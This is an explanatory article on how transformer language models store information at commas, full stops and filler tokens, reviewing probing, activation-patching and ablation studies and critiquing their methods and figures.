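# Information stored at punctuation, attention-sink, register and filler tokens in transformers

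## How a transformer holds information at positions and layers

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It takes a text cut into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and predicts which token comes next. It computes a long list of numbers, a vector, for every token and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. Researchers have found that the vectors at tokens with little meaning of their own, such as commas, often carry more information than the tokens themselves would suggest. The vectors at commas and full stops can hold a summary of the clause before them. The first token of a text, whatever it is, often draws a large share of the model's attention and is therefore called an attention sink. In models that process images, the vectors at blank patches can hold information about the whole picture, and some designers add extra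 tokens to the input, called registers, to hold that information instead. Some language models answer arithmetic questions better when a row of meaningless dots, known as filler tokens, stands between the question and the answer.

How much to make of these findings depends on what "hold" means, and that takes some machinery to pin down.

### Positions, layers and attention

A position is one place in the token sequence. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a fixed vector that is the same for every comma. In each layer, attention then brings in information from other positions, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector already there.

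Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. At any layer, it is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, information stays there until a later layer deletes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can store different content in different directions. Token embeddings mostly take up a small fraction of those dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues believe that some of the rest are often reserved for information about tokens at other positions.

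That information has to arrive through attention, the only operation that moves anything between positions. A layer has several attention heads working in parallel. From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position *i* with the key at position *j*, and the better the match, the more of the value at *j* it copies to *i*. In the formula from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, written here for a single pair of positions in a model that reads left to right, the weight is

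$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. This function, the softmax, turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Suppose a head at the third position gives scores of 3, 0 and 0 to the first three positions. The weights come out at about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and the head's output is the average of the three values in those proportions, passed through one more matrix and added to the stream. A head has no way to attend to nothing: if no position is relevant, the weights still sum to one and have to go somewhere, which matters for attention sinks.

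The sum in the denominator stops at position *i* because of the causal mask. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this mask as making the matrix of attention weights lower triangular, which means a token can read only from its own position and earlier ones. The first position can therefore attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1.

Later tokens cannot change the vectors at earlier positions, so software stores the keys and values of every position at every layer in a KV cache and reuses them. When a model processes the 501st token of a text, it computes vectors for that token alone and looks up the cached keys and values of the other 500. Later positions get information from a comma only through the comma's cached keys and values.

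### A grid of three layers and five positions

A transformer's computation can be drawn as a grid, with positions running across and layers running up. Each cell is one layer's work at one position. Because of how attention works, only higher layers at position *i* or later can read what layer *l* writes at position *i*. The one small exception is that, within a layer, the MLP at a position also receives what attention has just added there. On the grid, information moves only straight up or diagonally up and to the right.

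Suppose a toy model with three layers reads the five tokens "Awful soup, tastes so". A sensible next word is "bad". Here is one way the model could predict it.

| | 1: "Awful" | 2: "soup" | 3: "," | 4: "tastes" | 5: "so" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 3** | | | | | reads "negative" from position 3; the output layer turns it into "bad" |
| **Layer 2** | | | reads "negative" from position 1 and stores it | | |
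| **Layer 1** | writes "negative" | | | | |
| **Embedding** | Awful | soup | , | tastes | so |

In layer 1, the MLP at "Awful" adds a component to the stream that marks a negative judgement. In layer 2, a head at the comma attends to "Awful" and copies that component to the comma's position. In layer 3, a head at "so" attends to the comma, and the final output layer converts the result into a prediction. If the component were copied to the comma in layer 3 instead, the model would need a fourth layer to produce the answer, because heads in layer 3 read the vectors that layer 2 outputs.

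A head at "so" could also take a shorter route, skipping the comma and reading position 1 directly in layer 2 or layer 3. A model might use either route or both, and we can't tell which just from finding "negative" at the comma. Much of the disagreement over punctuation comes from this ambiguity.

### Width against depth

Inserting a meaningless dot between "tastes" and "so" expands the grid from 15 cells to 18. While the comma collects the judgement in layer 2, the dot can collect the fact that the subject is food, and "so" can read both in layer 3. Only the dot's cells in layers 1 and 2 can help predict the word after "so", because no higher layer can read what layer 3 writes at the dot.

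The dot cannot lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps. Moving information from one position to another takes a layer, so a chain in which each step needs the result of the last one has at most three links here, however many positions the sentence has. Extra positions let the model do more computation in parallel, but a longer chain requires more layers.

If each addition and multiplication counts as a step, the number of serial steps depends slightly on the length of the text, because adding *T* numbers two at a time takes about log₂ *T* rounds. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper bounds of this kind for Google's Gemma 3 models. For the largest, with 27 billion parameters, the bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ *T* steps for a text of *T* tokens, so doubling the text adds 20 steps. Sheffield,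 Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule of thumb for standard transformers. Each layer takes about 17 steps, plus four times the base-2 logarithm of the number of dimensions, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens (both logarithms rounded up), and the total depth is this sum times the number of layers. With 4,096 dimensions, going from about a thousand tokens to about a million raises the total by 13%, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

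Theoretical results support the same conclusion. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) finds that pause tokens, special learned tokens that delay a model's output, let a model of fixed depth compute more. It also proves that width cannot compensate for depth. For any number of layers, there is a larger number at which transformers can compute functions that the shallower ones cannot, even if the number of pause tokens in both can grow as any polynomial in the input length. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) describes padding tokens as controlling the width of a computation and looping, which means running the same layers again, as controlling its depth.

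A transformer can get past the limit on its depth by generating tokens. The last layer's output at one position determines the token that enters the first layer at the next, so the computation can continue through all the layers again. This is why written reasoning helps with long problems, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that in an ordinary transformer, generating tokens is the only way for later layers to pass information back to earlier ones. Some newer designs add depth in other ways. Sheffield and colleagues count the depth of a looped transformer as the depth of one loop times the number of loops, and models that feed their internal vectors back in as input gain a full pass of depth each time they do so. Dots already in the prompt do not add depth.

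### Why a comma might be a good place to store something

A non-semantic position is one whose token carries little or no information about the content of the text, such as a comma, a start token or an inserted dot. This definition covers only the token, and it is an open question in each case what the vector at that position contains a few layers up.

One reason to expect models to store information at punctuation is that the residual stream may have more spare room there. At a word, the stream has to carry the word's meaning, its role in the sentence and whatever the model needs to predict the next token, and space is scarce. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. A comma has less meaning of its own to carry. This argument is only suggestive, because every position has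 a stream of the same size, embeddings fill only a small part of it, and the architecture doesn't determine how much extra room a comma has.

The causal mask gives a better reason for storing information at delimiters, the tokens that mark a boundary in text. When a comma follows "Awful soup", both words are already visible at "soup", but the next word could have been "kitchens", and "awful" would then have described the kitchens. The comma is the first position where the whole clause is visible and has clearly ended. Later positions can then read one summary there instead of several words.

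Because of the same mask, a start token that opens every input cannot contain any information about the text that follows. Nothing comes before it, so its vectors are identical for every input.

### Three tests for stored information

Claims that information "is at" a position can mean three different things, and each calls for its own experiment.

The weakest claim is that the information is decodable, which means that some method can recover it from the vector. The usual method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on vectors with known labels. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) trained a probe to separate positive from negative sentiment, using the vectors at adjectives in short made-up film reviews. The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's own output layer to a vector from an intermediate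 layer, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the highest-scoring words. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens was systematically biased towards some words and worked poorly on several models, including BLOOM. The tuned lens is a trained decoder meant to fix these problems.

Even a perfect decoder would not show that a model uses the information it decodes. Tigges and colleagues found that a probe's direction could classify sentiment well but control it fairly poorly. They compared it with a direction found by distributed alignment search, which looks for the direction along which replacing values most changes the model's output. In the small model GPT-2, the probe was slightly better at sorting words by sentiment (89% against 86%, with GPT-4 as the judge). In another model, Pythia-1.4b, replacing the values along the probe's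 direction flipped 16.8% of the model's sentiment classifications of real film reviews, compared with 53.5% for the other direction. These results come from two different models, and the second method was expected to have some advantage because it was trained to change outputs.

A model causally uses information at a position if changing that information there changes the output as predicted. Ablation is a blunt test of this. It sets the vector to zero or to its average over many texts, or removes only one direction from it. Activation patching is finer. It replaces the vector with the one from a run on a different input, say "Lovely soup, tastes so", and checks whether the prediction moves from "bad" towards "good". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the swap matters, because putting a corrupted vector into a clean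 run tests whether the original was necessary, while putting a clean vector into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient.

The toy grid shows how one of these can fail. Suppose that "so" reads both the comma and "Awful", and that either alone is enough to produce "bad". Corrupting the comma then changes nothing, and a researcher might conclude that the comma has no effect. Placing the clean comma in the "Lovely" run would reveal its effect. Real models have such redundancy too. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that compensate when an experimenter disables another head, and cite a measurement in which they made up about 70% of the lost effect. Attention can also shift away from an altered position, so Tigges and colleagues froze the attention weights while they patched commas. Ablation can also overstate a position's importance. A vector of zeros may be unlike anything the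 model produces in normal use, and the damage may then show only that the model has broken. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence of this problem for some ways of corrupting the input.

Information at a position is content-specific if it varies with the input, so that a fixed average vector cannot replace it. A model can depend on a position that holds no content-specific information. If setting the position's vector to zero ruins the output but setting it to the average does no harm, the model relies on something there that is the same for every text. The direct test is to copy the vector from one input (the donor) into another and check whether the output changes to match the donor. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) did this with the KV cache in *Reading Between the Dots*. They took pairs of questions that differed in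 only one fact, copied the cached keys and values at the filler positions from one to the other, and checked whether the model gave the donor question's answer.

Swaps mislead when researchers count any change of answer as a success. In one of the tasks that Brauer and colleagues tried, most changes removed the original answer without producing the donor's, so they also tracked how far the donor's answer rose in the model's ranking. A swap also can't reveal information that the two inputs share. Swapping between "Awful soup" and "Lovely soup" can show that the comma stores a judgement, but not whether it also stores the topic. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) criticizes patching in general because the results depend on the contrast that the researcher chose and do not extend beyond it.

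## Summaries at commas and full stops: evidence that models use them

A delimiter summary is information about the preceding text that a model stores at a delimiter, such as a comma or full stop, and retrieves from there at later positions. The information must be specific to the content of that text and causally used, so a successful probe is not enough to show that a summary exists.

Tigges and colleagues first stated the idea in full in 2023, while studying sentiment. They called it the summarization motif and compared it to the special token that the designers of BERT, an older language model, added to collect information about the whole input. The models Tigges and colleagues studied had no such token, but in training they had learned to use ordinary commas, full stops and nouns in a similar way.

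### A summary at the word "movie"

In their simplest case, they gave the 12-layer GPT-2 small made-up reviews whose writer either found a movie incredible and enjoyed it or found it horrible and hated it. Each review ended with "Conclusion: This movie is", and the model had to continue with a word like "great" or "terrible". Heads at the last position could get all the necessary information directly from the adjective and the verb, so this case is not, strictly speaking, a delimiter summary.

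Tigges and colleagues traced the computation backwards with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. Four heads contributed most to the answer. Three attended mainly to the adjective and the verb, while the fourth, in layer 8, attended mainly to the second "movie", the one after "Conclusion". Two heads in layer 7 had copied sentiment to that word from the adjective and the verb. Replacing what these two heads pass on through "movie" shifted the logit difference (the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong word) by 7% and 4%.

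Those effects are small, and most of the main heads bypass the summary. A comma, a full stop and a colon all stand between the adjective and the second "movie", but "movie" was the only intermediate position where the output of attention heads mattered. A model can therefore store its summary somewhere else even when a clause boundary is available.

### Commas in stories about two people

Commas became important in a harder task. Tigges and colleagues wrote short stories in which one person hates parties and another loves them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text breaks off after "Jack feels very". To choose between "excited" and "nervous", the model must keep the two preferences apart and retrieve Jack's. The smallest model that could do this was Pythia-2.8b.

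At the last position, the most important heads attended most to the repeated name "Jack" or to "feels". Heads at those two words attended most to the comma after "Jack loves parties". Information about Jack's preference therefore seems to move in stages, from the phrase to the comma, then to the repeated "Jack" and "feels", and then to the last position. The order of the layers is consistent with this, since a head in layer 12 moved information from the comma to those two words, and heads in layers 17 and 22 attended to them from the last position. Tigges and colleagues did not fully identify which heads write to the comma.

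Attention patterns show which tokens a head attends to, but not how much the information at those tokens matters. To measure this, Tigges and colleagues froze the attention weights and then replaced only the value vectors with those from a story with the preferences reversed. Freezing the weights prevented heads from shifting their attention from a patched comma to the word "loves".

| What they replaced | Change in the logit difference |
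|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including its comma | −75% |
| The words before the comma, with the comma held at its original values | −38% |
| The commas alone | −37% |

The last two figures add up to the first, which is less surprising given that the attention weights were frozen. A head with fixed weights outputs a weighted sum of values, to which the words and the comma contribute separately. The more interesting result is that about half of the phrase's effect on the answer went through the comma.

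This measures how much the model uses the comma under its usual attention pattern. It does not show that the model needs the comma, since a model whose attention was free to change might recover much of the loss by attending to the words directly. Tigges and colleagues also found that some heads responded mainly to patched commas and others mainly to patched phrases, with some overlap. Reading summaries may therefore be a partly separate function, not just a side effect of attending to nearby emotional content.

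### The effect of distance

Tigges and colleagues ended each preference with a full stop, followed it with irrelevant remarks about hats, and compared the effect of patching the full stops with the effect of patching the phrases before them. The relative size of the two effects changed when more text came between a preference and the question about it.

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops divided by effect of phrases |
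|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

At a distance of 22 tokens, the full stops mattered 15% more than the phrases they ended. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summaries may become more important as models handle longer texts, though they describe the result as a first step. They tested four lengths of one kind of story, and 22 tokens is a very short distance for a modern model. We also can't tell from a ratio whether the effect of the full stops grew or the effect of the phrases shrank.

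The ratio also varies with the wording of the story. In the earlier version with commas, the two effects were 37% and 38%, a ratio of about 0.97. In the version with full stops and no added text, the ratio was 0.29. Punctuation is not the only difference between the versions, since a further clause about avoiding or joining parties follows each comma in the first. Neither ratio is a reliable general estimate of how much Pythia-2.8b relies on delimiters.

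### Commas in real film reviews

Made-up stories give researchers tight control, but a model might treat them unusually, so Tigges and colleagues then used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It contains 10,662 one-sentence film reviews labelled by people for sentiment. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and checked whether Pythia-2.8b ranked "positive" or "negative" higher. They kept only reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

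When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from every position in every layer, accuracy fell by 38 points, to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. The model had initially classified every review in the sample correctly, so any disturbance could only lower accuracy, and a control was essential. Removing random directions at all positions changed accuracy by less than one point.

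The paper reports these results in several ways that can look inconsistent but come from the same measurements. Guessing between two labels gives 50% accuracy, so a model at 100% is 50 points above chance. A drop of 38 points is therefore a 76% loss of above-chance accuracy, and a drop of 18 points is a 36% loss. The commas' share of the total loss is 18/38, or 47%, which is the "nearly half" in the paper's abstract.

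That share depends on the measure. Removing the sentiment direction everywhere reduced the logit difference by 71%, while removing it only at commas reduced it by 18%, about a quarter as much. The drop in accuracy counts only reviews that switch from right to wrong, so it gives a lot of weight to cases where the model was only just right. Between a quarter and a half is a fairer estimate than "nearly half".

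In another ablation, Tigges and colleagues replaced the entire vector at each comma, layer by layer, with the average comma vector from the whole dataset. Accuracy fell by 19 points, so the model had been relying on information specific to each review. Removing only the sentiment direction lowered accuracy almost as much, which suggests that nearly all the information the model used from the commas for this task was sentiment.

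Nobody placed these commas to mark the ends of opinions, which makes the size of the effect more impressive. A useful control would still be to remove the same direction from an equal number of words like "the" or "of", because sentiment may spread to many positions after an emotional word, and commas may be only some of them.

### The truth of a statement at its full stop

A model could store sentiment at a comma based on a single nearby word. A summary of whether a statement is true would need more processing, because truth depends on several words together. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found evidence of such a summary in Meta's LLaMA-2 family (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters).

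They gave the 13-billion-parameter model two labelled examples, followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and asked it to answer TRUE or FALSE. A second, otherwise identical prompt had Toronto in place of Chicago, which made the statement true. They saved the vectors from the Toronto run and patched them into the Chicago run, one position and one layer at a time. Then they measured how far each patch moved the model towards TRUE.

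Patches worked in three areas of the grid. The first was the name of the city, as expected, and the second was the end of the prompt, where the vectors already encode the answer. The third was between these, at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. The statement ends with the same word and full stop in both prompts, so any difference between the vectors there must have come through attention.

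Patching alone doesn't show what that difference is. The vector at the full stop might hold "this is true", or it might just hold "Toronto". Marks and Tegmark distinguished these possibilities with another experiment. They calculated the average difference between the vectors of true and false statements, using statements about cities and their negations. They then added this difference to the middle group of vectors while the model judged statements about the meanings of Spanish words. A score of 0 meant no effect, and a score of 1 meant that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The score was 0.85 for making the model treat false statements as true and 0.97 for the reverse. A direction calculated from statements about cities contains nothing about Spanish vocabulary, so the model was responding to something general.

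Plausibility may account for part of the effect. Marks and Tegmark also tried a direction that separates likely from unlikely text and has nothing to do with facts, and it scored 0.70 and 0.54. In the Spanish statements, truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95. The truth direction still did better, and its probes also worked on negated statements, where the true version is often the less likely text.

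The experiment is also weaker evidence about where the information is stored than about what it is. Marks and Tegmark added the direction at both the last word and the full stop, so their scores do not isolate the punctuation. Adding a direction also shows only that later positions can respond to it there, not that the model normally writes it there, so the patching results are better evidence for a summary.

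Another of their observations supports the argument that a full stop has more spare capacity. At the last word, the main differences between statements' vectors sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false. True and false statements separated more cleanly at the punctuation mark, where the token is the same each time.

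Larger models do not always rely more on delimiters. The two smaller models stored information about the whole statement at the closing punctuation for both cities and Spanish words, but the largest, with 70 billion parameters, did so only for cities. Adding the truth direction to statements about Spanish words still worked in that model, with scores of 0.81 and 0.95. Either the last word carried the effect or the model could use truth information at a position where it did not usually store it.

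### Full stops in a test of logical rules

Logical reasoning is a harder test because a model has to combine facts from several sentences. *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens* (Chauhan and Geiger, 2024) reported that, after training on such a task, GPT-2 small gathers crucial information about sentences and rules at full stops. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to two larger models and found large differences between them.

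Both studies use RuleTaker, a dataset of short texts with facts, rules and a question. For example, a text might say that Harry is tall and that tall people are round, then ask whether Harry is round. The answer is True, False or Unknown. Chauhan and colleagues retrained every weight of GPT-2 small on this task. For a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model, they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The peer-reviewed version, *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), adds that all three models performed close to random guessing before this training.

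They then set vectors to zero at the output of one layer at a time. They zeroed the vectors at the full stops and the question mark to test whether punctuation is necessary, and zeroed all the others to test whether it is sufficient. They also swapped the vector at the first full stop between two texts. In the table, layers are numbered from 0.

| | GPT-2 small | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
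| Parameters | 124 million | 1.3 billion | 2 billion |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Layers where punctuation is sufficient | 7 to 11 | first and last | 12, 15 and 17 |
| Layers where it is both necessary and sufficient | 5 of 12 | 1 of 24 | none |
| Swap of the first full stop | works best at layer 4 | works about 60% of the time at layer 4, about 20% elsewhere | almost no effect |

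In the last five layers, GPT-2 could answer from punctuation alone and failed without it. This may be weaker evidence for summaries than it seems, because of where the question mark sits. The prompts give the facts and rules first and the question last, so the text apparently ends with the question mark, and GPT-2 produces its prediction at the last position. Chauhan and colleagues do not state at which token they read the answer, but if it is the question mark, its importance in late layers is close to inevitable.

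After the final layer, the output layer uses only the vector at the last position, where the answer appears. Deleting all the other vectors therefore changes nothing, while deleting that one produces the same answer to every question. This is true whatever the last token is. If every prompt ended in "please", the vector at "please" would be both necessary and sufficient in the final layer, but that would not show that models use that word in particular to store their reasoning. Much the same holds a few layers earlier if the relevant information has already reached the last position.

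Chauhan and colleagues also tested the two marks separately in GPT-2, and the results fit this explanation. The question mark was both necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and the last five layers. Full stops were necessary only in layers 0 to 4, where they were not sufficient. The "5 of 12" in the table is therefore a result about the question mark, and provides very little evidence about whether full stops act as summaries.

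The same explanation fits DeepSeek less well, because punctuation in its last layer was sufficient but not necessary. If a single position supplies the answer and no layer remains to run, punctuation should be both sufficient and necessary, or neither. Perhaps the answer came from more than one position, or another layer ran after the zeroing. We can't tell without knowing where Chauhan and colleagues read the answer.

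In GPT-2, keeping only the full stops in layer 7 was enough for high accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the causal mask. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information moves from the full stops to the question mark in that layer. But full stops in the facts and rules come before the question, so their vectors cannot contain what it asks. With the question's words and question mark zeroed, the model should have no information about whether to judge Harry's height or his roundness. The result makes sense if some texts had a full stop after the question, or if the facts and rules alone were often enough to guess the label.

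### Problems with setting vectors to zero

Zeroing can break a model, and the risk is greatest in the sufficiency test, where almost every position is zeroed. A zeroed position still takes part in the computation, because the next layer gives it a key and a value that are the same for every input, and softmax assigns it some attention.

In one experiment on layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when Chauhan and colleagues zeroed every token except the question mark but, oddly, low when they zeroed only the full stops. They proposed that the other positions "dilute" the question mark. To test this, they kept the question mark, left the full stops at zero and restored one in fifteen of the other tokens, then one in five, one in two and four in five. Accuracy fell as they restored more.

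Restoring real vectors adds information, so it should not worsen results on a test of stored information. Dilution may correctly describe what happens inside the damaged model, but it is weak evidence about the intact one. In the peer-reviewed version, Chauhan and colleagues say they test both necessity and sufficiency because of the opposite problem, compensation by other parts of the network.

Accuracy drops from zeroing full stops in early layers are also harder to interpret. Zeroing a full stop in layer 0 removes nearly everything that marks it as a full stop, before it has gathered much information from other tokens. Later heads may then fail to build a summary there, so accuracy falls even though the position held nothing useful when it was zeroed. If the full stop also serves as an attention sink, zeroing it could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to its contents.

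### Swapping the first full stop

The swaps avoid most of these problems because they use vectors from real texts. Suppose one text begins by saying that Dave is nice, and another that Ben is purple. Chauhan and colleagues ran the model on the first text, replaced the vector at its first full stop with the corresponding vector from the second, and asked whether Ben is purple. The first text does not mention Ben, so if the model answers True, the information probably came through the full stop.

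In DeepSeek, the answer matched the second text about 60% of the time when the swap took place at layer 4 and about 20% at other layers. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. Swapping the words of the first sentence, without the full stop, worked well in early layers and much less well later. In GPT-2 this drop ended at layer 4, and DeepSeek had a large drop at the same layer. We would expect this if the sentence's content moves from its words to its full stop during the first few layers.

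The narrow peak puzzled Chauhan and colleagues, who reasoned that if full stops are necessary throughout layers 0 to 4, swaps should work throughout those layers too. The peak would make sense if the summary were useful only briefly. A swap would then affect the answer only after the heads have written the summary to the full stop and before later positions have read it, although the vector can hold the summary for many more layers. The failures after zeroing in layers 0 to 3 would come from damage to the position before it received its summary.

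These swaps are the best evidence for a delimiter summary among the RuleTaker results, because they use content from a particular sentence and count only answers that match the donor text. Gemma hardly responded to them, however, so the effect is far from universal. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that this may be because Gemma learned partly by imitating a larger model, or because the models can handle different lengths of text. They order the models from shortest to longest as GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma, but their own comparison lists 16,000 tokens for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma. The length explanation also conflicts with the suggestion by Tigges and colleagues that summaries matter more over longer distances.

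The three models differ in size, design, original training and method of fine-tuning, so nobody can identify the cause from them alone. Fine-tuning deserves more attention as a possible cause. GPT-2 had all its weights retrained on short texts in which every fact ends in a full stop, and it may have learned from them to store information at full stops. Fine-tuning all three models in the same way would help to settle this.

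### Swapping rules and layers

Chauhan and colleagues used the same kind of swap on the words of rules. In sentences of the form "if A, then B", they replaced the vector at B with the one from another rule and checked whether the model followed the new rule. In GPT-2, this worked about 50% of the time in the first layer and about 5% of the time from layer 6 onwards. The success rate started at about 30% in DeepSeek and dropped around layer 4, while in Gemma it started at about 25% and dropped around layer 7. Gemma therefore also moves the content of a rule away from its original words, or at least no longer depends on it there. The weak effect of swaps at the full stop suggests that Gemma keeps this content somewhere other than the full stop.

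For rules of the form "all A are B", by contrast, the rate never fell below about 40% in any layer of any model, and it was constant in DeepSeek and Gemma. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that these models return to such rules equally in every layer. A simpler explanation is that the answer would have matched about 40% of the time without the swap. After the last layer, no other position can read the vector at B, so a swap there cannot change an answer that appears later in the text. If the rate is still 40% there, the same rate in earlier layers is not evidence of a successful transfer. The constant 20% in DeepSeek's full-stop swaps probably has the same explanation, so the 60% at layer 4 has to be compared with that 20%.

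They also swapped whole layers, replacing one layer's output with another's at every position. The middle layers were the hardest to replace in GPT-2 and Gemma, while DeepSeek's layers became more interchangeable with depth. Layers were less interchangeable for "if" rules than for "all" rules, and Chauhan and colleagues speculate that the "if" rules are harder for the models. Because a layer swap changes all positions at once, it can show that a layer does something distinctive, but not whether it does so at words or at punctuation.

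### Evidence from larger models

None of these causal experiments used a large model from the past two years. The largest model, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 from 2023, summarized at the closing punctuation for some kinds of statement but not others. The more recent Gemma and DeepSeek models have 2 billion parameters or fewer. Because these models differ, it is unsafe to assume that the Pythia-2.8b results apply to much larger models.

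More recently, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) studied larger models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. In seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters, they trained decoders that could often rebuild a sentence from the vector at its full stop, but they acknowledge that this does not show whether the models themselves use that information. They then ran a causal test on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, replacing its vectors with approximations and checking whether it still gave the right answers. Because they replaced the vectors at every token of the input in every layer, the test cannot show whether the model used information from the full stops or only from the words.

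## How much of the preceding text a punctuation token holds

The experiments on commas and full stops tested for one fact at a time, such as whether a review was positive or a statement was true. The same vectors might hold much more of the text. To measure how much, researchers train a second network, called a decoder, to reconstruct the preceding words from the vector at a single position. If the decoder succeeds, those words are decodable at that position.

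### Rebuilding the text before a token

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, used a decoder to compare all kinds of ordinary tokens. They ran a text through a model, chose one token and collected its vectors from all the layers. A trained linear layer and a small MLP merged these into a single vector. They then trained a copy of the original model to generate the prefix, all the text before the chosen token, from that vector. Because the method merges the layers, it can't show at which layer the information arrives.

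The score for token *i* is

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the merged vector and $w_1$ to $w_{i-1}$ are the tokens of the prefix. A lower score means a better reconstruction. A decoder that was certain of every token would score 0, and one that gave a probability of one half to each of ten tokens would score 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9. As written, the score rises with the length of the prefix, so a fair comparison needs an average per token, which is how this kind of loss usually works.

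Razzhigaev and colleagues scored the tokens in random fragments of Wikipedia, using models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Punctuation and determiners (words such as "the" and "this") had the best average scores in every model, while nouns were among the worst. The researchers suggest that models may use these minor tokens to gather the overall meaning of a text. They call them "filler" tokens, by which they mean ordinary punctuation and function words, not dots inserted between a question and its answer.

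A simpler explanation for the ranking is that the score counts recovery of the text before a token but not of the token itself. In "Awful soup, tastes so", the vector at "soup" has to represent the word "soup", which doesn't improve its score. The comma has almost no meaning of its own, so more of its vector can reflect the surrounding words, even if no attention head uses it to store a summary.

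The high rank of determiners supports this explanation. A comma may be useful for a summary because it comes at the end of a clause, but "the" usually begins a phrase, and determiners still score about as well as punctuation. Both kinds of token have little meaning of their own.

The decoder is also a complete language model and can fill gaps with plausible guesses, so a good score reflects both the vector's contents and the quality of those guesses. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the results may depend on the decoder's design and training. The ranking of the different kinds of token is therefore more informative than any single score, since the same decoder rebuilt the text from all of them.

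They also found that the vectors at tokens that gave better reconstructions tend to change from one layer to the next in a way that a single matrix, shared by all tokens, can approximate well. This would fit a position that mostly carries information forward without processing it much. However, the correlation ranges from 0.56 in Gemma-2-9b to 0.05 in Llama-3-8B, so the "strong correlation" in the paper's abstract exists in only some of the 13 models.

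### Deleting punctuation from the text

Razzhigaev and colleagues tested whether minor tokens matter by deleting them from the input and measuring how well models answered questions. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and BABILong-4k, which hides simple facts in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text from books. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Stopwords are very common words such as "the" and "and".

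| | Original text | No punctuation | No articles | No stopwords | No stopwords or punctuation | Deletions chosen by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** | | | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 37.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 35.1 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 35.6 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
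| **BABILong-4k** | | | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 37.7 | 38.6 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 30.8 |

Deleting all punctuation lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points, while deleting stopwords lowered it by 3.0 to 6.5. With the full text, Llama-3-8B scores 18 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It loses about 6% of that margin without punctuation and 36% without stopwords. The paper's abstract mentions both kinds of token together, which makes punctuation sound more important than it is on this test.

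The gap is narrower on BABILong, where removing punctuation lowered scores by 2.9 to 5.1 points. This might be because delimiters matter more in long texts, as Tigges and colleagues suggested, or because a planted fact is harder to find when no full stops separate it from the sentences around it.

Deleting tokens is a poor test of what they store because it changes the text. Without "to" and "from", a reader can't tell which way a flight is going. Many standard stopword lists include "not", and removing it from an exam question changes the answer. Unpunctuated prose is also unusual in training data, so a model may handle it badly for reasons unrelated to what punctuation stores. Deletion can also understate the role of commas, since a model that normally stores a summary at a comma might store it at the next word when the comma is missing.

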